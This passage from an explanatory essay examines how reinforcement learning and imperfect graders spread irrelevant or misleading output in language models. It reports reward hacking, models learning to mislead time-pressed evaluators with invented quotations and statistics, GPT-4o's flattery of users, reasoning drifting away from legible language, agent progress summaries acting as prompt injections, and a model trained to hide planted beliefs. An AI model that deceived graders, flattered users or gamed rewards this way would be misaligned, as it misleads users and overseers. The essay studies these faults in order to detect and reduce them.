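| Plain | 1.0 | −1 | 1.0 | +0.90 |
| Plain | 1.0 | −1 | 0.0 | −1.09 |
| With tangent | 1.1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.09 |
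| With tangent | 1.1 | +1 | 0.1 | −0.90 |

In the first group, the mean reward is 1.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the plain answers get an advantage of −1 and the answers with the tangent get +1. A bonus of 0.001 would give the same advantages. Training therefore makes both plain answers less likely, even though they are correct. In the second group, differences in correctness raise the standard deviation to about 0.5, and the average advantage of the answers with the tangent is only about +0.10.

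The change between these extremes is gradual. In a large group where half the answers contain the tangent and it has no effect on correctness, the tangent's average advantage is 0.10 when 50% of answers are correct, 0.16 at 90%, 0.45 at 99% and 1 at 100%. As the model gets better at a task, the grader's minor preferences have more influence on what the model learns from it.

In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. Besides the main reward for each task, they gave secondary rewards for short answers and, in writing, for a high score from a reward model. In the last 20 training steps, 16% of the groups of mathematics answers used in the update contained only correct answers, so the length reward alone determined which of those answers were reinforced. Dropping the secondary rewards raised the mathematics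 score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3.

Their training used GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each part of the reward separately before adding them together. They calculated that if all eight answers in a group are correct but one has a secondary score 0.01 lower than the rest, that one gets a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only −1.87. A trivial difference in the secondary score can therefore count for more than a wrong answer. Their remedy gives all fully correct answers the same secondary score. On average, it did better than seven existing methods and better than dropping the secondary rewards.

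A magnified preference can also be useful. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) rewarded a small model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to 30 competition problems. They adjusted the reward by at most 0.05, according to how the model's uncertainty varied during its reasoning. When the whole group agreed, the division largely cancelled the adjustment's small coefficient, so the advantages were nearly as large as those for a real disagreement. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was about 2 points higher than without the adjustment. A judge model rated the preferred reasoning as more relevant and less repetitive than randomly chosen correct reasoning, but weaker on most other criteria.

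The danger is greatest when the small differences are mostly noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from product recommendation, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it. One vote out of 40 can get the same advantage as a unanimous choice. The paper calls this a worst case and finds that rewards of exactly 0 or 1 avoid it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with a reward model, whose scores are noisy, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

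Removing the division would shrink the advantages in the first worked group to −0.05 and +0.05, but it can also stop a model from learning from a secondary reward that developers need. In an experiment reported in *GDPO* (2026), a model learned to use software tools from one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the right format, compared with none when the division was removed. For a simple verifier, it is safest to reward only correctness, which is why *EFRame* (2025) uses such binary rewards wherever possible.

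### The bias towards longer wrong answers

GRPO can favour irrelevant text even when the grader gives no extra reward for it. In its original form, GRPO divides each output's contribution to the update by the output's length. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token wrong answer gets a weight of −0.01, while each token of a 400-token wrong answer gets −0.0025, so padding a wrong answer reduces the penalty per token. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, because they get a larger reward per token.

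Liu and colleagues identified this length bias in March 2025. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without a prior imitation stage, had produced steadily longer outputs during training, and many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argued that the length bias might have caused part of the growth. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, and found that all five made the same division by length, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length and the division is harmless.

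Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that received a reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. With ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy.

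Later papers mostly agree on the direction of the bias but not on its size. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on wrong answers contributed significantly to longer outputs. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets strengthen the effect because the model gets most problems wrong at first. In a small test on 100 school arithmetic problems, *R²PO* (2026) compared a GRPO model after 100 training steps with a later version. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, about 5%, while the average correct answer stayed at 212.

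According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance within each step, but it matters more in the related algorithm GSPO. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated an experiment with the corrected algorithm and found the same performance trends. *λ-GRPO* (2025), however, argues that the available corrections only partly remove the tendency to write too much.

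The length bias is probably a modest cause of irrelevant output. It acts mainly on answers that are already wrong, and developers can remove it by changing a line or two of code. The more basic limitation remains after this correction, because every token of an output still gets the same advantage.

### Reasoning text that drifts from ordinary language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A verifier that checks only the answer does not directly constrain these steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) examines whether training with such a verifier can make the chain of thought stop resembling ordinary language.

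They define a model's language drift as

the average over prompts x of KL(P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x)),

where P is the distribution of human language over reasoning and answers together. Their first theorem states that training on correct answers alone sets no limit on this quantity. The proof constructs a policy that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the right answer. Moving the model towards this policy never lowers the reward, but makes the drift as large as one likes. The second theorem states that imitation does have a limit, because the model must keep matching a fixed set of examples, which lies at a fixed distance from human language.

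The reward in this argument includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers often omit that penalty when they use a verifier. Liu and colleagues did so, arguing that a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, remains accurate however much the outputs change. The checker does remain accurate about the answer, but it doesn't constrain the reasoning text.

The first theorem shows only that drift can happen. If strange wording makes no difference to the answer, training on average pushes the model neither toward it nor away from it, as with a useless tangent. Sullivan and Koller therefore propose another cause. When a model can solve a task with abilities it already has, training mainly makes those abilities more reliable. But if it must discover a new method, they expect new ways of writing to come with it, since nothing selects against them.

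To test this, they used three small pretrained models and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times by having it imitate written solutions. Three other language models, which could not see the original question, then read the first 0%, 10% and so on up to 90% of each piece of reasoning and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. The legibility column gives the difference between the two training methods, summed over the cut-off points as an area under a curve. A negative number means that reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

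| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The differences were almost the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01). Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had more to discover. This fits the hypothesis.

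Llama and Gemma models from different reinforcement learning runs were also worse than models trained by imitation at following one another's reasoning, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09. Each run seems to have changed the models' reasoning in a different way.

The drift was mild. In one example, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", then correctly gave the cost of the grooming as $70. In another answer it wrote "2 − 25 = 23" and again ended with the right number. A program that checks only the last line would give both answers full marks.

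These results come from one dataset and three models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The only model that did not drift also differs from the others in size, training data and starting accuracy, so the evidence that new tasks cause drift is at most suggestive. The test may also favour imitation, because the models used as readers had probably seen many solutions in the dataset's style.

Sullivan and Koller's most pessimistic claim is that developers cannot limit drift without limiting reward. They prove it but do not test it, and the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Human language gives every possible answer some probability, including wrong ones, so a model that always gives the right answer has infinite drift by their definition, even if it reasons in ordinary English. They acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can satisfy the theorem, but reply that on problems people cannot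 solve, ordinary human reasoning followed by a correct answer would mean the words had changed meaning. They assume here that no reasoning that people would recognise as normal leads to the answer, which is doubtful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to explain afterwards.

Text that looks strange or irrelevant to a human reader may still help the model. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the model became much less likely to give its original answer, so it was using what it had written. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from the reasoning of leading models considerably reduced their performance.

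### What finer credit assignment adds

Instead of giving every token the same advantage, a training program can estimate where in an answer the prospects of success improved. A value function, like the second network in PPO, estimates the expected final reward from any point in the text. The change in that estimate over a passage shows how much the passage contributed. In this constructed example, the answer is correct and gets a reward of 1:

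| Passage | Expected reward before | Expected reward after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Digresses on the history of algebra | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Solves the equation | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |

If the whole answer had a single advantage, all three passages would get +0.5. An accurate value function gives the digression an advantage of zero, even in one sample, which greatly reduces the effect of luck on training.

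However, the value function doesn't change the average update, because it is subtracted as a baseline. If the grader adds 0.1 to the reward for digressions, an accurate value function will learn to predict the bonus and credit it to the digression. It also won't stop an aside from spreading along with a successful method. Liu and colleagues also point out that training a value model for a large language model takes a lot of computation, which is why developers tend to prefer methods such as GRPO that don't use one. An inaccurate value model also introduces errors.

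Scoring each step separately can change the average result, because it changes what training rewards. A grader that reads every paragraph can give a digression zero or a negative score even when the final answer is right. *SocialRL*, which trains models for conversation, gives a reward for each turn instead of one for the whole exchange. Someone or something then has to judge every step, which is easy for a formal proof but much harder for an essay or a business negotiation. If the training program adds up positive scores, an answer with more steps can also earn more, so the model may pad its answers, much as the Pong agent prolonged its rallies.

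### What to measure in a large training run

According to the theory, the important quantity is the difference in average reward between outputs with a tangent and otherwise similar outputs without it. Companies could calculate this difference from their training records, but they rarely publish such figures.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a partial exception. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175%. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally tended to score outputs containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

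The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions, and some model outputs containing the words ended up in the examples used for later imitation training. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

This is good evidence that a small, unnoticed preference in a grader can spread through a large production system, but it doesn't show how much of the increase the preference caused. OpenAI gives the share of datasets in which creature outputs scored higher, but not the size of the difference. Those outputs may have been more playful in other ways that raised their scores. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the training data together, so the effect of the reward alone is unknown.

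In a more decisive study, researchers would take a large sample of outputs from the training run, delete only the tangent from each, and score both versions with the same grader. The difference in scores would be the bonus for the tangent. For tangents within the reasoning, they would also have the model continue from the text with and without the passage, many times each, and compare how often it reached the right answer. They would then calculate the advantages applied in training, especially in groups where every answer was correct.

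A second training run, without the bonus but otherwise identical, would show how much of the habit came from the grader. If the tangent became just as common in that run, it must have come from the starting model, helped the model reach the answer, or spread along with something else that helped.

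## Whether graders notice irrelevant output

A useless tangent spreads most steadily when the grader gives a bonus for it, and GRPO can magnify even a tiny bonus. The bonus can arise without anyone intending it. A reward model can learn it from the preference data that developers train it on, and a person grading long answers in a hurry can give one directly.

### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

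Developers fit a reward model to pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The gap between the two scores gives the predicted probability P of that choice. Fitting adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected),

added up over all the pairs. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, derive the update that follows. Each pair moves the weights in the direction

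(1 − P) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)),

where ∇r is the direction that raises an answer's score fastest. The first factor measures surprise. A pair that the model already predicts with 90% confidence gets a push of 0.1, while a pair it gets badly wrong, with P at 10%, gets 0.9.

The second factor contains every difference between the two answers. If the chosen answer is more accurate, longer, full of bullet points and warmer in tone, the update raises the score for all four qualities, because the label records only which answer won, not why. Over many pairs, differences unrelated to people's choices cancel out, but differences that merely accompany good answers remain.

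Suppose the longer answer wins in 60% of pairs, and a reward model can measure only length. To give the longer answer a 60% chance of winning, the best fit scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. The reward model adds these points every time, even though people rejected the longer answer in 40% of pairs, so a policy can gain them by padding. A real reward model also measures signs of accuracy and relevance. If it measured these perfectly, and they fully explained people's choices, the best fit would include no bonus for length, but the bonus remains because accuracy is harder to learn than length.

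### Length as a substitute for quality

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the extent of this in an earlier generation of models. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. They then grouped outputs by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared rewards before and after training within each group, so that any gain within a group could not come from writing more.

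| Preference data | Average tokens before training | After | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: people's choices between answers to general questions | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack: upvotes on technical answers | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD: automatically generated preferences on conversations | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% is less reliable than it looks, because WebGPT answers grew so much that few groups contained outputs from both before and after training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the lengths closer, and the share was then 15%. The Stack figure may be high because those answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

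In WebGPT, people chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy examples. The reward model learned almost nothing from most pairs. When it made a confident prediction, it usually scored the longer answer higher, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had chosen the shorter one.

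They also trained models without a reward model, using a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. A panel of language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. The length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens, about half of PPO's 230, so most of PPO's additional text seems to have added very little to its win rate, even with these raters. The raters may have favoured length too, but they did not judge on length alone, since the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model won only 48% of the time.

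Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found new problems, such as a bias towards the styles of particular language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tried to explain one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and identified six suspected weaknesses, including redundant elaboration.

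### A direct test of topical drift

Length is only a rough guide to irrelevance, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Lu and colleagues tested relevance more directly. They took answers that people had preferred and had a language model rewrite each one in three ways:

1. A longer version with the same content, still on topic.
2. A shortened version of that longer text.
3. A longer version with stylistic elaboration that could drift mildly off topic.

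One prompt is a question about why the Kardashians are so famous. The on-topic rewrite is wordy but covers only the family's television show, businesses and influence. The drifting rewrite covers similar topics, then moves on to how social media has blurred the line between public and private life, and ends with a question about what this reveals about society's values.

Lu and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with versions they had trained to account for relevance. Their method, CARP, uses a second network to reconstruct the prompt from the answer. The reconstruction should get worse as the answer strays further from the request, and training uses the reconstruction error as an extra signal. The table shows how often each reward model scored the shorter version higher, and how often it scored the on-topic version above the drifting one.

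| Reward model | Shorter scored above longer | On-topic scored above drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2 billion parameters | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| CARP, 2 billion | 48.2% | 56.4% |
| Ordinary, 9 billion | 24.6% | 50.0% |
| CARP, 9 billion | 48.0% | 64.2% |

The larger ordinary model did no better than chance at giving the drifting version a lower score, and the smaller one scored that version higher about 60% of the time. Yet the larger model picked the better answer in 83% of pairs on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A developer who looked only at that benchmark would have no reason to suspect a problem with relevance.

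The test is small, and these results cover only prompts about general helpfulness. The test also controls only partly for length. In the Kardashian example, the drifting version is roughly 230 words long and the on-topic version about 165. The ordinary model might have penalized the drift but rewarded the additional words enough to offset the penalty, which would have the same effect on training as missing the drift. Lu and colleagues also did not report asking people which rewrite they preferred, and some readers might enjoy the musings.

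Another of their results suggests why reward models are so weak here. On a separate test, their measure of relevance scored an original answer above a padded or flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time, so it does detect some differences. But on pairs of answers that people had judged, it scored the chosen answer higher only 48.7% of the time. Both answers in such a pair usually address the question, so people rarely choose between them on relevance. Preference data may therefore contain few examples that could teach a reward model to mark down a tangent, however carefully people chose.

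### People who grade under time pressure

Human graders can read for meaning, but models can learn during training to exploit the graders' limits. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using 7-billion-parameter models and two tasks for which the researchers already knew the right answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code for a competition-style problem.

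The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model fitted to evaluations of similar arguments and once with one fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. For programming, they first watched people check code. These evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset.

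Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per output and the students had ten.

| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
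| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. In one of the reading experiments, evaluators did worse than chance when judging the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the evaluators had not become lazy.

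To find out whether reinforcement learning itself had caused the problem, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a correct reward. The reading model now earned its reward only for the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test in the dataset, an average of 34 per problem. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the evaluators' tendency to accept wrong outputs grew much less than before. The imperfect rewards had therefore caused most of the problem. However, because the correct reward did not depend on the reading model's arguments, these stayed unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure.

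The evaluators judged correctness rather than relevance, but their comments show how a weak grader can change the form irrelevant material takes. Before training, the model invented evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. Evaluators noticed this and were less likely to approve the answer. After training, the model invented quotations and statistics that appeared to support its answer, which made the fabrication harder to detect.

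These models are small by today's standards, and graders with more time or better tools would make fewer mistakes. But the problem would remain wherever checking an answer properly takes more time than the grader is willing to spend.

### How a flattering model passed OpenAI's checks

Companies combine several rewards, test the resulting model and have experts try it before release. In April 2025, these precautions failed to stop an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

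OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A modest change in the weights given to different rewards can turn a penalty for flattery into a bonus, even if no single reward is badly wrong. In an invented example, the primary reward takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer, while users' feedback adds 0.5. With a weight of 1 on the primary reward and 0.2 on feedback, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, it raises the total by 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04 points.

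Automated evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well.

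That trial could not provide an independent check, because OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well when other users rate it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first, shorter account, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller account, the company promised to add tests for flattery and to let testers' impressions block a release even when the metrics looked good.

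### How the goblins went unnoticed

A test for flattery will not detect an unrelated habit, such as overusing the word "goblin". When GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI started to investigate its verbal habits. OpenAI reports that a safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for both words to be included in the check. The company learned that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52% only because of that request. The totals did not seem especially alarming, and the cause remained unknown for months.

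After GPT-5.4 arrived in March 2026, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases users had reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". A second investigation traced the habit to the Nerdy personality, which was instructed to use playful language. OpenAI's figures imply that Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

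Researchers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then found that the reward for the Nerdy style was the one that favoured the creature words. Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI's post mentions only a reward signal and does not identify the grader. In either case, the grader scored the goblins as successful examples of the style, rather than overlooking them as a verifier overlooks a digression.

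Although OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, the habit spread to other responses. The company describes a loop that could spread it further. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention a creature, and developers reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for imitation training. Imitation training teaches the model to copy everything in its examples, so the habit can then spread without a grader rewarding it. Besides goblins and gremlins, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant.

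OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads the company's research, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something more like a goblin. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Willison (2026) quoted that instruction on 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

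No evaluation had detected the mentions of goblins. OpenAI contrasts them with faults that make a test score collapse or a training measurement jump, and that point to a specific change. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and may even be charming, so a grader who reads a single answer has no reason to object. The fault becomes visible only across thousands of answers, and somebody must think of the word before they can count how often it appears.

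### Why these were the easier cases

A defender of current practice can reply that OpenAI found and corrected both faults. The worst of the flattery lasted only days. The goblins took longer to find and correct, but they were mostly amusing, and the investigation gave OpenAI better tools for auditing its models. This fits Drexler's account, in which developers keep selecting for useful behaviour after release because users complain when a product annoys them.

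The reply is strongest for faults that users can see and dislike. Both of these faults were of that kind, and both were discovered because people remarked on them while the formal tests showed nothing wrong. The goblins were also easier to trace because the word is distinctive. Once somebody suspected it, a text search could count it in every release, break the count down by personality and find it in the training data. A text search cannot do this for unneeded background that is worded differently each time. Readers may mistake such background for thoroughness, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators mistook invented statistics for evidence. Those researchers add that developers who check a few outputs by hand can be misled in the same way.

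Some output never reaches a user. *‘Be Transparent Only If Asked’* (Pearl, 2026) reports on six further incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its progress on long tasks so that a later instance could continue the work. In 27 cases during training, the summaries functioned as prompt injections, meaning text that manipulates a model that reads it. To its credit, OpenAI found these cases, but it had to look in text that no customer would have complained about. An agent's unscored actions can be even harder to review.

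The known cases also cannot show what share of faults companies catch, because nobody can list the ones they missed. Not all of the known faults were fully corrected, either. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model, but it released GPT-5.5 with the goblin habit still in its weights and an instruction in Codex to suppress it.

### Estimating what goes unseen

A company could estimate the unseen share by auditing a random sample of the outputs that its training rewarded. Readers with no time limit would mark every passage that does not serve the request. The company would then have the original grader rescore each answer without the passage. Unless the score rises, the passage went unseen or earned a bonus, so the unseen share is

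irrelevant passages whose removal does not raise the score / all irrelevant passages.

Suppose the readers mark 400 passages as irrelevant, and removing 240 of them does not raise the score. The unseen share is 60%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points if the passages are independent. Careful readers also miss some passages, and the company could estimate how many by inserting 100 known tangents into other answers before the readers begin. If they find 80, the 400 passages they marked are probably about 80% of a total of 500. If the grader also failed to penalise the 100 that the readers missed, the unseen share rises to 340 out of 500, or 68%.

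Researchers already use planted faults to test auditing methods. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses a model from an earlier auditing exercise. Researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then to hide those beliefs. Because the number is known, auditors can count how many they missed. However, planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. A detector based on a model's internal activity had identified deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but when Wen and colleagues tried a similar detector on errors that ordinary training had produced, it did little better than guessing.

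A company could estimate how many unwanted habits a model has, including those nobody has noticed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same model separately. If one finds 30 unwanted habits, the other finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The teams have found 42 between them, so about 18 remain unseen. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, but a habit that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other, so the true number is likely to be higher. Giving the teams different material would help, since *Diff Mining* found that different collections of text can reveal different biases.

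Automated searches can extend the audit to features people would not think to check. *UNMASK* (2026) searches labelled text for surface features that predict the labels. On RewardBench 2, a collection of preferences for testing reward models, it found known length and formatting biases without any hint about what to look for. In one of the collection's six parts, none of the 95 candidate features was significant. That part may have had no surface bias, or it may have had one that the search's features could not express.

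## Whether penalties for off-topic output remove it

A company that knows its grader rewards some kind of tangent can subtract points for that tangent during training. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, such as the one OpenAI gave Codex about goblins, this penalty changes the model's weights. Whether it removes the tangent depends mainly on how reliably the tangent can be detected.

### When a tangent still pays

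Suppose a tangent earns a bonus b from the main grader. A detector, usually a second model, catches it with probability p and subtracts c. On average, the tangent changes the reward by

b − p × c,

so it still pays when b is greater than p × c. Take a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5. A tangent that the detector catches 60% of the time changes the reward by 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and training makes it rarer. One that it catches only 5% of the time gains 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075 and spreads. The break-even catch rate is 20%.

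The number of tangents a detector catches is a poor measure of whether a penalty has worked, because training can replace tangents the detector catches easily with tangents it usually misses. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 20 contain the first kind and 4 others contain the second. The detector flags about 12. After training, one answer contains the first kind and 30 others contain the second. The detector now flags about two, a fall of more than 80%, although the number of answers with a tangent has risen from 24 to 31.

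Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the detector must catch the tangent more often to stop it from spreading. In the earlier group of four correct answers, two with the tangent, those two each get an advantage of +1 if the detector misses both and −1 if it catches both, however large the penalty. If it catches only one, their advantages average about −0.39. When these cases are weighted by their probabilities, the tangent spreads unless the detector catches it at least about 41% of the time, roughly twice the rate needed without the division.

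A developer could raise the penalty instead. Without the division, a penalty of 2 brings the break-even rate down to 5%. But detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose the main grader gives 0.1 points for a useful caveat, and the detector mistakes it for a tangent 10% of the time. The caveat still gains 0.05 points on average with a penalty of 0.5, but it loses 0.1 with a penalty of 2, so training removes it.

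### Penalties written during training

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write penalties during training. They trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories, each against a reward model fitted to preferences. Every five steps, a large model checked 32 recent outputs for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one penalty to the list. A smaller judge model checked every output against the list and subtracted 0.5 for each penalty that applied.

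| Training | Counselling benchmark, best → final | Story benchmark, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 → 3.37 | 58.9 → 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 → 3.80 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. With penalties, the benchmark scores peaked higher and fell less. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, but the difference at the end of training was even larger when a different judge graded it (3.54 without penalties, 4.06 with them).

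Under the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In the run with penalties, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening, and training then started to discourage it. Some rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates.

By the end of training, replies from the model trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the penalised model. This comparison overstates the method's effect, because the list came from the penalised run and so contains only habits that somebody had already named, and the benchmarks are better evidence.

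Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the better answer had none of the listed habits, and trained a new reward model on these and the original 30,000 or so. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the new model again improved on the benchmark and then declined, and it picked up mostly different habits. The listed habits were easy to reduce, as Drexler would expect of learned patterns, but the new reward model failed to penalize others, as Byrnes's account suggests.

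Habits also spread to text that the reward model never scored. In the story task without penalties, the share of reasoning passages naming the online forum that supplied the prompts rose from 1% to 59%. Penalising the reasoning text as well can hide a behaviour without ending it, because the model may stop mentioning what it still does.

### Charging for length

Developers can sometimes remove a bonus from the reward model itself. A 2024 method called ODIN trains a reward model to produce two scores, only one of which tracks length, and discards that score before reinforcement learning begins. This suits features that a program can count, which excludes irrelevance.

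For reasoning models, the usual approach is to charge for length directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives one simple formula:

reward = 1 − γ × length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

If γ, the penalty per token, is 0.0001, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.9 and one of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8. Applying the penalty requires no judgement about relevance. It lowers the score for every tangent, but it lowers the score just as much for useful text of the same length.

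The results vary widely. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) penalized a 1-billion-parameter model 0.005 points per token. *The Halt Vector* (2026) tested a penalty that used one length budget for all problems. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave no reward to answers over a fixed length limit. AMC and AIME in the table are American mathematics competitions.

| Source and penalty | Test | Average tokens | Accuracy |
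|---|---|---|---|
| *Selective Latent Thinking*, charge per token | School arithmetic | 78 → 29 | 53.9% → 35.6% |
| *The Halt Vector*, one budget for all problems | AMC | 6,280 → 5,911 | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, 4,000-token limit, 7B model | AIME 2024 | 13,241 → 3,230 | 55.4% → 55.6% |
| Liu and colleagues, 6,000-token limit, 8B model | AIME 2024 | 9,899 → 3,867 | 66.4% → 63.5% |

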